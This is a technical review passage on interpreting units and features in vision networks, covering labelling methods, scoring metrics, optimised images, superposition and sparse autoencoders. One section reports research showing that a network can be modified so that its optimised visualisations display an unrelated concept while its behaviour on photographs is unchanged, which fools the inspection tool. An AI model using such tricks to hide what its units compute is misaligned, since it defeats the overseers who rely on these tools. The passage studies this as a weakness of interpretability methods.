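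Language models can now write the labels. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a model examples that excite a dictionary feature and has it describe their common concept in one sentence. One feature was labelled as green vegetation, especially the textures, veins and shapes of leaves and grass. A model then uses this label and the captions of new image patches to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each patch. This is a poor test for geometric features, because a caption might mention tall grass or a brown bird but will rarely give an edge's direction. A feature tuned to orientation could therefore score badly even with the right label.

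### Matching units to outlined regions

An older method replaces the person or language model with a fixed list of labels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset called Broden, in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials in photographs. It also labels scenes, textures and colours. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the dataset. The positions above that level form a region $M$, which they compared with the region $L$ that carries a given label:

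$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\sum|M\cap L|}{\sum|M\cup L|}$$

The sums run over images. IoU (intersection over union) is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Each unit receives the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

A label that covers many positions can't score much above that cut-off. $M$ covers about 0.5 per cent of all positions, so a colour that covers 12.5 per cent of them can reach an IoU of at most 0.005/0.125, or 0.04. A unit that fired only on that colour would therefore not qualify as a detector of it.

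Broden has no category for shape, so a curve neuron can't receive the label "curve", though it might receive "wheel" or "plate". Bau and colleagues asked people to judge the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise places, using only units that people had already found interpretable. The judges accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth, compared with 82 and 91 per cent of labels written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden's limited choice of simple concepts.

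The method did produce good evidence that single units are worth labelling. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of the fifth layer's 256 channels, which removes no information, and found detectors for 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than before the rotation. If every direction were equally easy to name, the rotation would have made little difference.

### Images optimised to excite a unit

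Neither top photographs nor outlined regions can settle whether a unit responds to a curve or to something that usually comes with it. An optimised image offers another clue. As Nguyen and colleagues describe, the search usually starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase

$$a(x)-R(x)$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$ and $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural. Without the penalty, the result is often fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. The penalty can favour smooth images, for example, or discourage extreme brightness. If a unit responds to birds and not to the branches they sit on, the search has no reason to draw a branch.

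The search may still produce an image that isn't specific to the unit. For example, an image optimised for a classifier's hartebeest output can also excite its impala output, because the two antelopes look alike. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend maximising a unit's activation relative to the other units in its layer. For a curve neuron, this would penalise features that also excite neighbouring neurons in the curve family.

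*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could interpret such images. Volunteers saw panels of 100 images optimised for one AlexNet unit and were asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the volunteers said yes for 59 per cent of output units, but for under 5 per cent of units in the hidden layers tested, conv5 and fc6. However, the practice examples taught volunteers to answer no when the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect curve detector would have counted as uninterpretable.

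### When the optimised image misleads

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images show almost anything. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from images produced by optimisation. For example, an altered output unit can copy the network's "feather" unit when the input is a photograph and its "donut" unit when the input comes from optimisation. The unit then detects feathers in photographs, but its optimised image shows a donut. Altering the whole output layer in this way reduced accuracy on photographs only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

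A second trick needs no classifier. Optimised images usually excite units far more than photographs do, so Geirhos and colleagues added components that stay at zero for every photograph and become active only above the range of excitation that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, another image-classification network, then had nearly identical optimised images, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

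These are deliberate manipulations, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary InceptionV1. They optimised an image for each output category and compared its activations in earlier layers with those of photographs. Through the first two-thirds of the network, activations for an optimised cat image were about as similar to those for cat photographs as activations for photographs of unrelated categories were. The similarity rose only in the last third. This is a serious problem for using these images to explain how the network processes photographs. It is weaker evidence against images optimised for curve neurons, because the test covered only units in the last layer, and far fewer layers separate a curve neuron from the pixels.

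Two units can also share the same best and worst images but respond differently to other images. Suppose two units each receive the brightness of two pixels, from 0 to 1. One computes $0.99x_1+0.01x_2$ and the other $0.01x_1+0.99x_2$. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their best and worst images are the same. But if only the first pixel is white, one unit responds at 0.99 and the other at 0.01. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's best and worst images doesn't guarantee better predictions than always guessing the midpoint between its two extreme responses. They recommend using optimised images to explore what a unit might do but not to confirm it. For neuron 3b:379, the confirmation came from the drawn arcs.

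### More natural optimised images

Later methods produce images that people and networks recognise more easily. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changes the optimised image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those for chosen reference photographs, rather than maximising the unit's activation directly. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 per cent of the new images to the category they were meant to show, compared with 21 and 29 per cent for two older methods. The 58 people in a user study also found the new images easier to interpret.

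For hidden units, though, the reference photographs are the ones that activate the unit most, so the optimised image isn't independent of them. If they all show clocks, the optimised image may acquire a clock face even when only the rim matters to the unit. Görgün and colleagues try to prevent this by giving more weight to earlier activations that contribute to the unit's response. That should suppress a clock's background, but it can't remove a part of the clock that contributes a little to the response.

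Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that when photographs are chosen by an activation threshold, most will be only just above it, because strong activations are rare. If activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, for example, 63 per cent of those above any threshold lie within 100 of it. A small change in the threshold can therefore replace many of the examples and lead to a different label. Zhou and colleagues instead weight each natural image in proportion to $e^{\beta s(x)}$, where $s(x)$ is the unit's activation and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high values. When they slightly raised the target activation in a two-dimensional toy problem, the selection shifted between a quarter and just over a half less than it did with a hard threshold.

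They steer an image generator toward this weighted distribution to produce images for features of DINOv3. Görgün and colleagues object to generators in general because one can't tell which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator. A generator trained on photographs tends to draw a curve as part of an object, which brings back the ambiguity that optimisation was meant to remove.

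Optimised images sometimes agree with natural ones. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), they matched the best natural examples for directions representing six concepts, including cars and cats. But even a recognisable optimised image may produce a response well outside the normal range. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), a model's predicted response in a face-selective brain area was about four times as high for an optimised image as for a photograph of a face.

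### One unit, several verdicts

Common scores for how well a label fits a unit can disagree completely. Gale and colleagues compared them on the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. One unit, fc6.1199, looked like a detector of monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, and the index that compares the best class with the mean of the others was 0.92. But the full set included 1,241 photographs of monarchs, and about 95 per cent of these activated the unit less than the top 60 did, including 72 that didn't activate it at all. A lower threshold included far more monarchs, but more than 99 per cent of the photographs above it showed something else.

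In layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested scored above 0.9 on the class index, but only 14 had top-60 sets in which more than 90 per cent of the photographs came from one class. Gale and colleagues concluded that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers. The rarity of monarchs partly explains the false alarms, since only about one photograph in 580 showed one. A unit that fired for every monarch and for just 1 per cent of the other photographs would still produce nearly six false alarms for each monarch. But rarity can't explain why some monarchs failed to activate fc6.1199.

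They also examined the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. None reached the 75 per cent that earlier researchers had required of an object detector, and for one unit none of the top 60 photographs came from a bus category. This may be partly because Broden marks a bus wherever it appears, while the photographs used for the recheck have one category each, so a bus in the background doesn't count.

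An invented example shows how the scores come apart. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images contain the curve, and that a unit fires on all 100 and on 900 others. Recall is the share of curve images on which the unit fires, which is 1. Precision is the share of the unit's firings that fall on curve images, which is 100/1,000, or 0.10. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of other images on which the unit stays silent:

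$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}900}\right)\approx 0.95$$

F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a way that stays low if either is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times0.10\times1}{1.10}\approx0.18$$

The unit is an excellent curve detector by balanced accuracy, although the curve is absent nine out of ten times it fires. It might respond to curves, fur and text, or to some broader property that curves share with other things.

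### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, brought 19 existing methods for scoring labels into one framework. Each method compares a list of the unit's activations on a set of inputs with a list of whether the label applies to each input. The methods differ in the formula they use, the inputs, who or what decides where the label applies, and whether each entry stands for a whole image, a pixel or a word. Network Dissection, for example, computes IoU from labelled pixels. Asking people whether a label fits the images that most activate the unit measures only precision.

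Oikarinen and colleagues then tested whether each formula's score falls when the label becomes too narrow or too broad, as a good score should. Their missing-labels test randomly removes about half the places where the label applies. Their extra-labels test adds the label at random places until it applies to about twice as many. A formula passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of units, both for real units and for simulated ones that match their labels perfectly.

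The table applies the same changes to invented numbers. The first column of results repeats the example above. The other two are for a perfect unit, which fires on exactly the 100 curve images, so every score starts at 1.

| Score | Unit with 900 extra firings | Perfect unit, half the labels removed | Perfect unit, labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
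| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Removing half the labels doesn't change recall, and doubling the number of labels doesn't change precision. Balanced accuracy hardly falls in the missing-labels test because the 50 images that lose their label are added to 9,900 that were already unlabelled. If the concept appeared in one image in 1,000 instead of one in 100, balanced accuracy would fall by only 0.00025, while F1 would still drop to 0.67.

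Rarity explains most of the failures that Oikarinen and colleagues found. Of the 18 formulas they tested, only F1, IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests. Recall, balanced accuracy and the difference in mean activation failed the missing-labels test, precision failed the extra-labels test, and plain accuracy failed both. Oikarinen and colleagues use the label to predict the unit's firing, so their names for precision and recall are the reverse of those used here, and they call this version of balanced accuracy "inverse".

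Correlation also failed when computed from 25 top images and 25 random ones, a common way to save money. If a label wrongly covers an extra 1 per cent of images, a random sample of 25 contains on average only 0.25 such images, so the error usually goes unnoticed.

A scoring formula can pass the tests and still be unreliable, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the formulas on units with known labels, such as those in a classifier's output layer. They measured how well each formula ranked correct pairs of units and labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, while F1 and IoU both reached 0.81 and precision reached 0.67. Correlation may do better because it uses the full range of activations, whereas the other three need a threshold to decide when a unit is firing.

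The experimenter decides how common a concept is among drawn stimuli, which can make a score higher than it would be on photographs. Suppose half the drawings in a battery are arcs, and the unit from the invented example again fires on every arc and on one in eleven of the other images. Its precision is now 0.92 and its F1 is 0.96, although its behaviour hasn't changed. A high F1 on drawings therefore doesn't mean that most of a unit's firings on photographs come from arcs.

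### How well current labels do

Even the best labels explain little of how units respond across all images. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested five automatic labelling methods on 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Paid workers marked which images each label fitted. The correlation between labels and activations averaged 0.19 for the best method and between 0.12 and 0.16 for the rest. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for under 4 per cent of the variance.

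Workers' mistakes probably lowered these figures. They were wrong about 13 per cent of the time, and if a concept appears in 1 per cent of images, that error rate produces about 15 false reports for each true one. The researchers reduced the problem by combining the workers' answers with a vision model's predictions. They also showed workers more of the images likely to affect the correlation. The best method was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two of the others used a language model to write the label and did no better than simpler methods, perhaps because they focused on the images that activated the unit most and so produced overly specific labels.

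Network Dissection did worse in an automatic comparison, with correlations of 0.12 for ResNet-50 and 0.03 for the transformer. The comparison may be partly unfair, because the method is designed for a map of activations but received a single number for each transformer neuron, copied to every position. The late layers also respond to things like animal species, which Broden lacks. Oikarinen and colleagues say the method might do better on earlier layers. None of these figures measures how well "curve" would fit a curve neuron.

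### Where drawings and photographs disagree

Labels inferred from optimised images and from photographs match well for the strong responses of curve neurons such as 3b:379, but less often for units in deeper layers. Photographs gave better labels for AlexNet's red-wolf output and InceptionV1's neuron 4a:406, because the optimised images showed too few of the properties that mattered. For the curve neuron whose most activating photographs showed clocks, optimised images gave the better label.

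In Bau and colleagues' AlexNet trained on places, Network Dissection labelled a fourth-layer unit "crosswalk", while a person had called it "horizontal lines". Both labels may describe the unit's top photographs equally well, because crosswalks contain parallel stripes. Network Dissection could not have chosen "horizontal lines", because Broden has no such label. Gratings and photographs of crosswalks taken from different directions could help decide between the two. If the unit responds to a horizontal grating with no road around it, but not to a crosswalk whose stripes run vertically in the picture, "horizontal lines" is the better label.

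## Why overlapping concepts lead to wrong attributions

The labels "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines" are hard to tell apart because the concepts overlap. Many geometric concepts overlap, so a unit that seems to respond to one may be responding to another. The overlap can be in the shapes themselves, in the pictures that show them, or inside the network, and a test for one kind of overlap can miss the others.

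Some concepts share parts. A circle contains arcs of every orientation, so any drawing of a circle also shows those arcs, and an arc detector should respond to it. Rearranging the arcs could test AlexNet's supposed circle detector. Turning each quarter of the circle by 180 degrees in place preserves the amount of ink and the full range of orientations. But the ends of the quarters would still meet, now in four sharp points, and an arc detector inhibited by corners would stop responding, just as a circle detector would. Both the rearranged figure and the intact circle used for comparison therefore need gaps between the quarters.

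Other concepts are distinct but often appear together, as clocks and circles do in photographs. To find out which one a unit responds to, an experimenter can show the network each without the other. If the confusion comes from the test images, better ones remove it. If the two concepts usually appeared together in the training images, the network may never have learned to distinguish them, and new test images can reveal the problem but not fix it.

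Two concepts can also share directions inside the network even if they have no parts in common and rarely appear in the same picture. A drawing of a plain line then produces activations that point partly along the direction for curves, although it contains no curve. To detect this, the experimenter has to vary the strength of each concept, alone and in combination, and measure how the reading for the other changes.

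### Five concepts in two dimensions

Shared directions are unavoidable when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. In their toy models of this superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress a list $x$ of $n$ concept strengths into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then recover the list:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for concept $i$. Each concept's strength is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. With five concepts and two dimensions, if every concept is always present ($S=0$), the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the rest. At $S=0.8$ it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At $S=0.9$ it stores all five, and their directions point to the corners of a pentagon.

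Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart (cosine 0.31), and non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart (cosine −0.81). Suppose one direction stands for curves and its neighbour for lines, and we read each concept by projecting the activations onto its direction. A line of strength 4 then gives a reading of 4 × 0.31 = 1.24 on the curve direction, which is higher than the reading of 1 from a real curve of strength 1.

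The ReLU and the constants $b$ can filter out some of this interference. When only concept $i$ is present, at strength 1, the training loss contains the following penalty for every other concept $j$, where $I_j$ is the importance of concept $j$:

$$I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

Negative overlaps cause no interference because the ReLU sets them to zero, and a negative $b_j$ does the same for small positive overlaps. In the pentagon, a squared length of 1.45 for each direction and a $b$ of −0.45 would remove the interference at strength 1, but the network would then miss any curve weaker than 0.31. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained used a $b$ closer to zero. The table shows readings on the curve direction, first for directions of length one with no threshold and then for a squared length of 1.45 and a $b$ of −0.45.

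| What is present | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Curve at strength 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Line at strength 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Line at strength 4 | 1.24 | 1.34 |
| Both neighbouring concepts at strength 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Curve and one distant concept, both at strength 1 | 0.19 | 0 |

The threshold removes the reading for an ordinary line but not for a very strong one. It subtracts the same amount from the readings for the line and the curve, so it can't change which is higher. With or without the threshold, a line of strength greater than 3.24 gives a higher reading than a curve of strength 1.

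This matters for drawn stimuli because they can excite a unit far more than ordinary photographs do, as the best arcs did with neuron 3b:379. If a plain black line on a white background activates the direction for lines that strongly, it may also activate overlapping directions that no line in a photograph would. The experimenter could then call a unit polysemantic because of a response that never occurs in normal use.

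One precaution is to lower the contrast until the strongest responses fall within the range that photographs produce. This shows whether the response to lines matters in practice, but not what causes it. A curve neuron that responds weakly to edges because it sums the outputs of line neurons would also stop responding to edges at low contrast.

The last two rows of the table show errors that a battery with one shape per drawing can't reveal. Two concepts that cause no error alone can together produce a false curve, and a distant concept can hide a real one. Photographs contain many concepts at once, so both errors could occur in them.

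A two-dimensional example probably exaggerates the problem, because the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the cosine between the line and curve directions is 0.05, a line would need a strength of 20 to match a curve of strength 1, though many small overlaps can still add up. Elhage and colleagues think it is very unclear how much of the toy models' behaviour carries over to real networks.

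Correlation between concepts also changed the arrangement. The toy networks placed concepts that occurred together at right angles if they could, and side by side if they could not. With still less room, they merged two such concepts into one direction, where either concept alone at strength 1 gives a reading of 0.71. Concepts that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions. An experimenter testing a curve neuron would naturally draw similar shapes, such as lines and angles, and these are a good check for shared parts. But superposition could make a curve direction overlap with something unrelated, such as fur, which an experimenter choosing shapes that resemble curves would leave out.

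### Red triangles

In the toy models, the experimenter knows the right answer because they chose the concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) extends this to image classifiers with a generated dataset called Elements. Each image contains several objects, and the experimenter sets every object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position.

Concept activation vectors are directions found with labelled examples. A linear classifier learns to separate a layer's activations for images that contain a concept from its activations for random images, and the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. Projecting an image's activations onto this vector gives a single number, which an experimenter can mislabel just like a neuron's activation.

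By their definition, the vector $v_1$ for one concept is entangled with a second concept if every image containing the second scores higher on $v_1$ than every image without it:

$$a^{+}_{2}\cdot v_{1}>a^{-}_{2}\cdot v_{1}$$

Here $a^{+}_{2}$ and $a^{-}_{2}$ are the activations for any image with the second concept and any image without it. This condition is so strict that most vectors would fail it even for their own concept, since the classifiers were typically right 80 to 95 per cent of the time. In practice, Nicolson and colleagues compared vectors by cosine similarity.

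They trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, and the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. In the second, only triangles could be red, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors was slightly positive. In the third, red and triangles appeared only together, and the two vectors were almost as similar as two separately trained vectors for the same concept.

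The third result may be weak evidence about the network. If the probe images follow the same rule as the training images, the images that contain red are the same ones that contain triangles. Both classifiers then learn from equivalent examples and should find the same direction, whatever the network has learned. Probing the third network with red squares and blue triangles would show whether its activations distinguish the two concepts.

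Vectors for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative cosines with each other. An object can have only one colour, so the vector for red partly encoded "not blue" and "not green". A low reading on the red vector could therefore mean that an image lacks red or that it contains a lot of blue.

Entanglement also distorted a common measure of how a network uses a concept. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which a tiny step along the concept's vector would raise the network's output for that class:

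$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{\#\{x\in X_k:\nabla h_k(a(x))\cdot v>0\}}{\#X_k}$$

$X_k$ is the set of images in class $k$, $a(x)$ is the layer's activations for image $x$, and $h_k$ maps those activations to the output for class $k$. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles scored highly across several layers in the first network. In the second network, red also scored highly, although the definition of the class doesn't include colour.

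Nicolson and colleagues call the score for red misleading. They think the second network is unlikely to have relied on colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. That accuracy rules out a network that needs red to recognise a triangle, but not one that counts red as extra evidence, since red never appears without a triangle in this dataset and using it as evidence never causes an error. Comparing a striped red square with a striped blue one would test whether the network does this. If the red square raised the output for striped triangles more, the score for red would be at least partly right.

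Position can be entangled with a concept in the same way. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors trained on images with stripes on the left scored highly, but those trained on images with stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors. Results can also differ by layer, as the vector for "cross" appeared to make one class more likely in one layer and less likely in the next, even though classifiers for shapes were over 93 per cent accurate in every layer tested.

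### How much correlation is too much

Elements jumps from weak to complete association between red and triangles. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) varied the correlation more gradually, though with text. They generated sentences with known values for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area), changed how often chosen pairs of values occurred together, and tested two language models. Probes trained to detect the concepts stayed equally accurate up to a correlation of 0.5, then became less accurate, but still did better than every SAE up to 0.9.

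Most dictionary features predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes limited to a few features generally stopped improving at about ten. The top-ranked feature for a concept may therefore be selective for it and still miss many of its instances.

A version of this test with drawn shapes would be easy to build. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) introduced ConceptShapes, a family of datasets in which each image contains two shapes and the combination determines its class. Properties such as colour and outline appear with probability $s$ in the classes assigned to them and $1-s$ in the others. At $s=0.5$ they are independent of the shapes, and at $s=1$ the shapes determine them. If the classes are equally common and half are assigned a given colour, the colour's correlation with that half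 is $2s-1$. The text probes began to degrade at a correlation of 0.5, which would correspond to $s=0.75$. Opsahl and Antun trained their classifiers with $s=0.98$, a correlation of 0.96.

### Features that mix a part with its whole

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can mix two concepts even if their directions in the network are at right angles. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed this with an SAE that had a single feature for two planted concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the feature learned the more common one correctly. When the less common concept could occur only with the more common one, the feature pointed mostly at the more common concept, with about a quarter as much of the other mixed in.

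An image that shows a circle also shows an arc. Suppose that 80 of 100 images show an arc alone and 20 show a circle, and that the network represents "arc" and "circle" as perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. A feature that points exactly along "arc" reconstructs the 80 arc images perfectly but makes a squared error of 1 on each of the 20 circle images, for a total of 20. Tilting the feature about 13 degrees toward "circle" raises the error on each arc image to 0.05 but lowers it on each circle image to 0.55. The total falls to 15.3, so minimizing the error favors the tilted feature.

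The tilted feature then responds at 0.97 to an arc and 1.20 to a circle. An experimenter who ranked shapes by response would label it a circle detector, although it mainly tracks arcs. Increasing the penalty on active features doesn't prevent this, because circles never occur without arcs, so the tilt never makes the feature active more often. When Chanin and colleagues made the two concepts less likely to occur together, the feature instead acquired a negative component of the second concept.

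The problem arises when an SAE has too few features to represent all the concepts. Chanin and colleagues tested for it in SAEs trained on language models. They added 64 features to each SAE, continued training, and measured how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones. After subtracting the movement expected along random directions, they found that the movement was largest in narrow SAEs but never reached zero, even with 65,536 features.

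Making the SAE wider can produce the opposite error, called feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing when a more specific one is available. For example, a feature for American cities does not fire on New York because New York has its own feature. An arc feature could likewise stop firing on circles if circles have their own feature. Whether it looks like a circle detector would then depend on the SAE's width, even though the network is the same.

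*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test with planted concepts that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. An SAE with a more flexible encoder, called matching pursuit, improved its reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between directions without learning the planted concepts. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned the right features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same benchmark to check common scores against the planted concepts, because a score can be highly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

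Failing such a test is stronger evidence about a method than passing it. An SAE that can't recover concepts planted as straight directions is unlikely to do better in a real network, but one that can may still fail on photographs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) raises a similar concern about generated scenes, which may be too visually simple to test larger vision SAEs.

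### When one feature can isolate a concept

A single feature cannot represent some concepts, however well it is trained. A dictionary feature with a ReLU is active when $w\cdot x+b>0$, where $x$ is the network's activation vector, $w$ is the feature's row of encoder weights and $b$ is a constant. The vectors that satisfy this condition form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary.

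Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set $C$ of activation vectors and ask when a half-space can contain all of $C$ and none of the remaining vectors $D$. Their answer uses the convex hull, the smallest region that contains a set and every straight line between its points. One feature can isolate the concept exactly when

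$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)}=\varnothing$$

that is, when the two hulls don't meet. (The bar adds the boundary of the region.) Several features that must all be active can isolate it under a weaker condition:

$$\mathrm{Conv}(C)\cap\overline{D}=\varnothing$$

Now only the rival points themselves have to stay outside the concept's hull, because each feature can exclude different rivals.

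Suppose a target concept is at the point (0, 0), and four other equally common concepts are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). No straight line can separate the target from all four. One feature might be active where the coordinates add up to less than 0.5, which includes the target and the concepts to its left and below it. Another might be active where they add up to more than −0.5, which includes the target and the other two concepts. Each feature is active for three concepts, so its F1 for the target is only 0.5. Only the target activates both features, so the pair has an F1 of 1.

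Zhang and colleagues use this point to answer the usual complaint about polysemantic units. Discarding a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts may remove a boundary that a group needs to be selective. The argument is sound, but it supports only the group's label. Calling either feature in the example a detector of the target would still be wrong two times out of three.

Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on clusters of points in two dimensions, ranked the features by F1 for one cluster, and required increasing numbers of the top features to be active together. For a cluster surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.405 with one feature to 0.887 with seven. In a Top-K SAE, which keeps only the $k$ highest scores for each input, it rose from 0.441 with one feature to 0.958 with three. They reported the group size with the best score and included groups of one, so the gain could never be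 negative, but the gain here is far too large to be an accident of that choice. The cluster may need fewer than seven features, since they ranked the features without checking whether their boundaries complement one another.

A concept that needs a group of features in one SAE may still be easy to isolate. For example, one boundary could separate an outlying cluster, and in some SAEs a single feature isolated it perfectly. In another SAE, the best feature scored only 0.475 and three together scored 0.996, because the dictionary's boundaries were poorly placed for isolating the cluster. Zhang and colleagues also tested ten classes of photographs and five of text. Among ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a group, but when Top-K SAEs were included, 12 of the 15 got their best overall score from a single Top-K feature. A Top-K feature is active only when it outranks competing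 features, and these comparisons add boundaries to the region where it is active.

The theorems describe what well-chosen weights could achieve, but training may not find those weights. They also cover only groups whose members must all be active. Suppose arcs of different orientations form a ring of activation vectors, with blank images in the middle. The ring's convex hull includes the middle, so no such group can separate arcs from blank images. A group of features that each cut off one stretch of the ring can separate them if only one feature needs to be active. This is a more natural way to read the ten curve neurons of InceptionV1.

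Zhang and colleagues also measured how often overlap leads to the wrong label. Using overlapping clusters, they selected the best group of features for a concept, then looked for the concept that best described that group. The second step returned a different concept in 80 to 83 per cent of cases for clusters where every feature active on the whole cluster was also active on the whole of another. It did so in less than 5 per cent of cases for clusters that lay inside another's region but contained none themselves. A search for a concept's best unit should therefore also check whether that concept is the best label for the unit.

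### Overlap in use

The angle between two features says how much they could interfere, but they only do so when both are active. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ of an SAE as

$$I_{ij}=\rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between their decoder directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of inputs on which both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. Two features with a cosine of 0.31 that are both active on 1 per cent of inputs, with an average product of 4, have an interference of 0.012. Two with a cosine of only 0.05 that are both active on 30 per cent, with an average product of 1, have 0.015.

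A stimulus battery can change how often two concepts occur together and how strongly each appears. If lines and curves rarely occur at the same position in photographs, a large overlap between their features may have almost no effect on those images. The same overlap would matter in drawings that combine lines and curves at high contrast.

In SAEs trained on a small language model, the overlap between directions grew during training, but effective interference fell from its peak because the SAEs had mainly separated the features that were active together. Interference was still substantial. When the encoder and decoder had independent weights, as they usually do, the interactions between features amounted to 40 to 50 per cent of the reconstruction's energy (its average squared length) if their signs were ignored, and 15 to 25 per cent after positive and negative terms partly cancelled.

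These figures describe how decoder directions combine in the reconstruction, so they don't mean that half of a feature's activity is false. The encoder weights determine whether a feature fires. Costa and Tolooshams found that pairs of features that were often active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, but that this overlap had little effect on the encoder. An experimenter who looked only at the decoder might wrongly conclude that one feature responds to the other's concept.

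The pentagon shows how an encoder can do this for one pair, and why it can't for every pair. With the curve direction at (1, 0) and the line direction at (0.31, 0.95), encoder weights of (1, −0.325) give a reading of 1 for a curve and 0 for a line of any strength. But they also double the reading for the curve's other neighbour, at (0.31, −0.95), from 0.31 to 0.62. These weights therefore work well only if the other neighbour rarely appears. Costa and Tolooshams caution that their measure doesn't establish what features mean or how they affect the network's output.

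### Pulling correlated directions apart

If entangled vectors come from training each one separately, training them together might keep them apart. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, added a penalty for overlap to the usual training of concept activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\|CC^{\top}-I\|_F^2$$

The rows of $C$ are the concept vectors. When they have length one, the entries of $CC^{\top}$ are the cosines between them. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of this matrix and those of the identity matrix $I$, so it is zero when all the vectors are at right angles to each other. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty's importance relative to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$, which measures how well each vector fits its own concept.

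They tested the method on photographs of faces and on generated images of birds, in which each type of beak came with a particular tail 70 per cent of the time. In both cases the vectors ended up at or near right angles to each other, and on average they separated images with and without their concepts almost as well as before. But some face concepts, such as "young", became harder to detect, while others, such as "pale skin", became easier. When $\alpha$ was too large, performance collapsed, because directions at right angles need not correspond to any concept.

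In a further experiment, Erogullari and colleagues planted an error to see whether the method would help to fix it. They printed a timestamp on 40 per cent of photographs of blond people and 0.5 per cent of the others, so that a network would learn to use it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from the activations reduced accuracy on clean photographs, but removing the separated vector left the network accurate on both clean and timestamped photographs.

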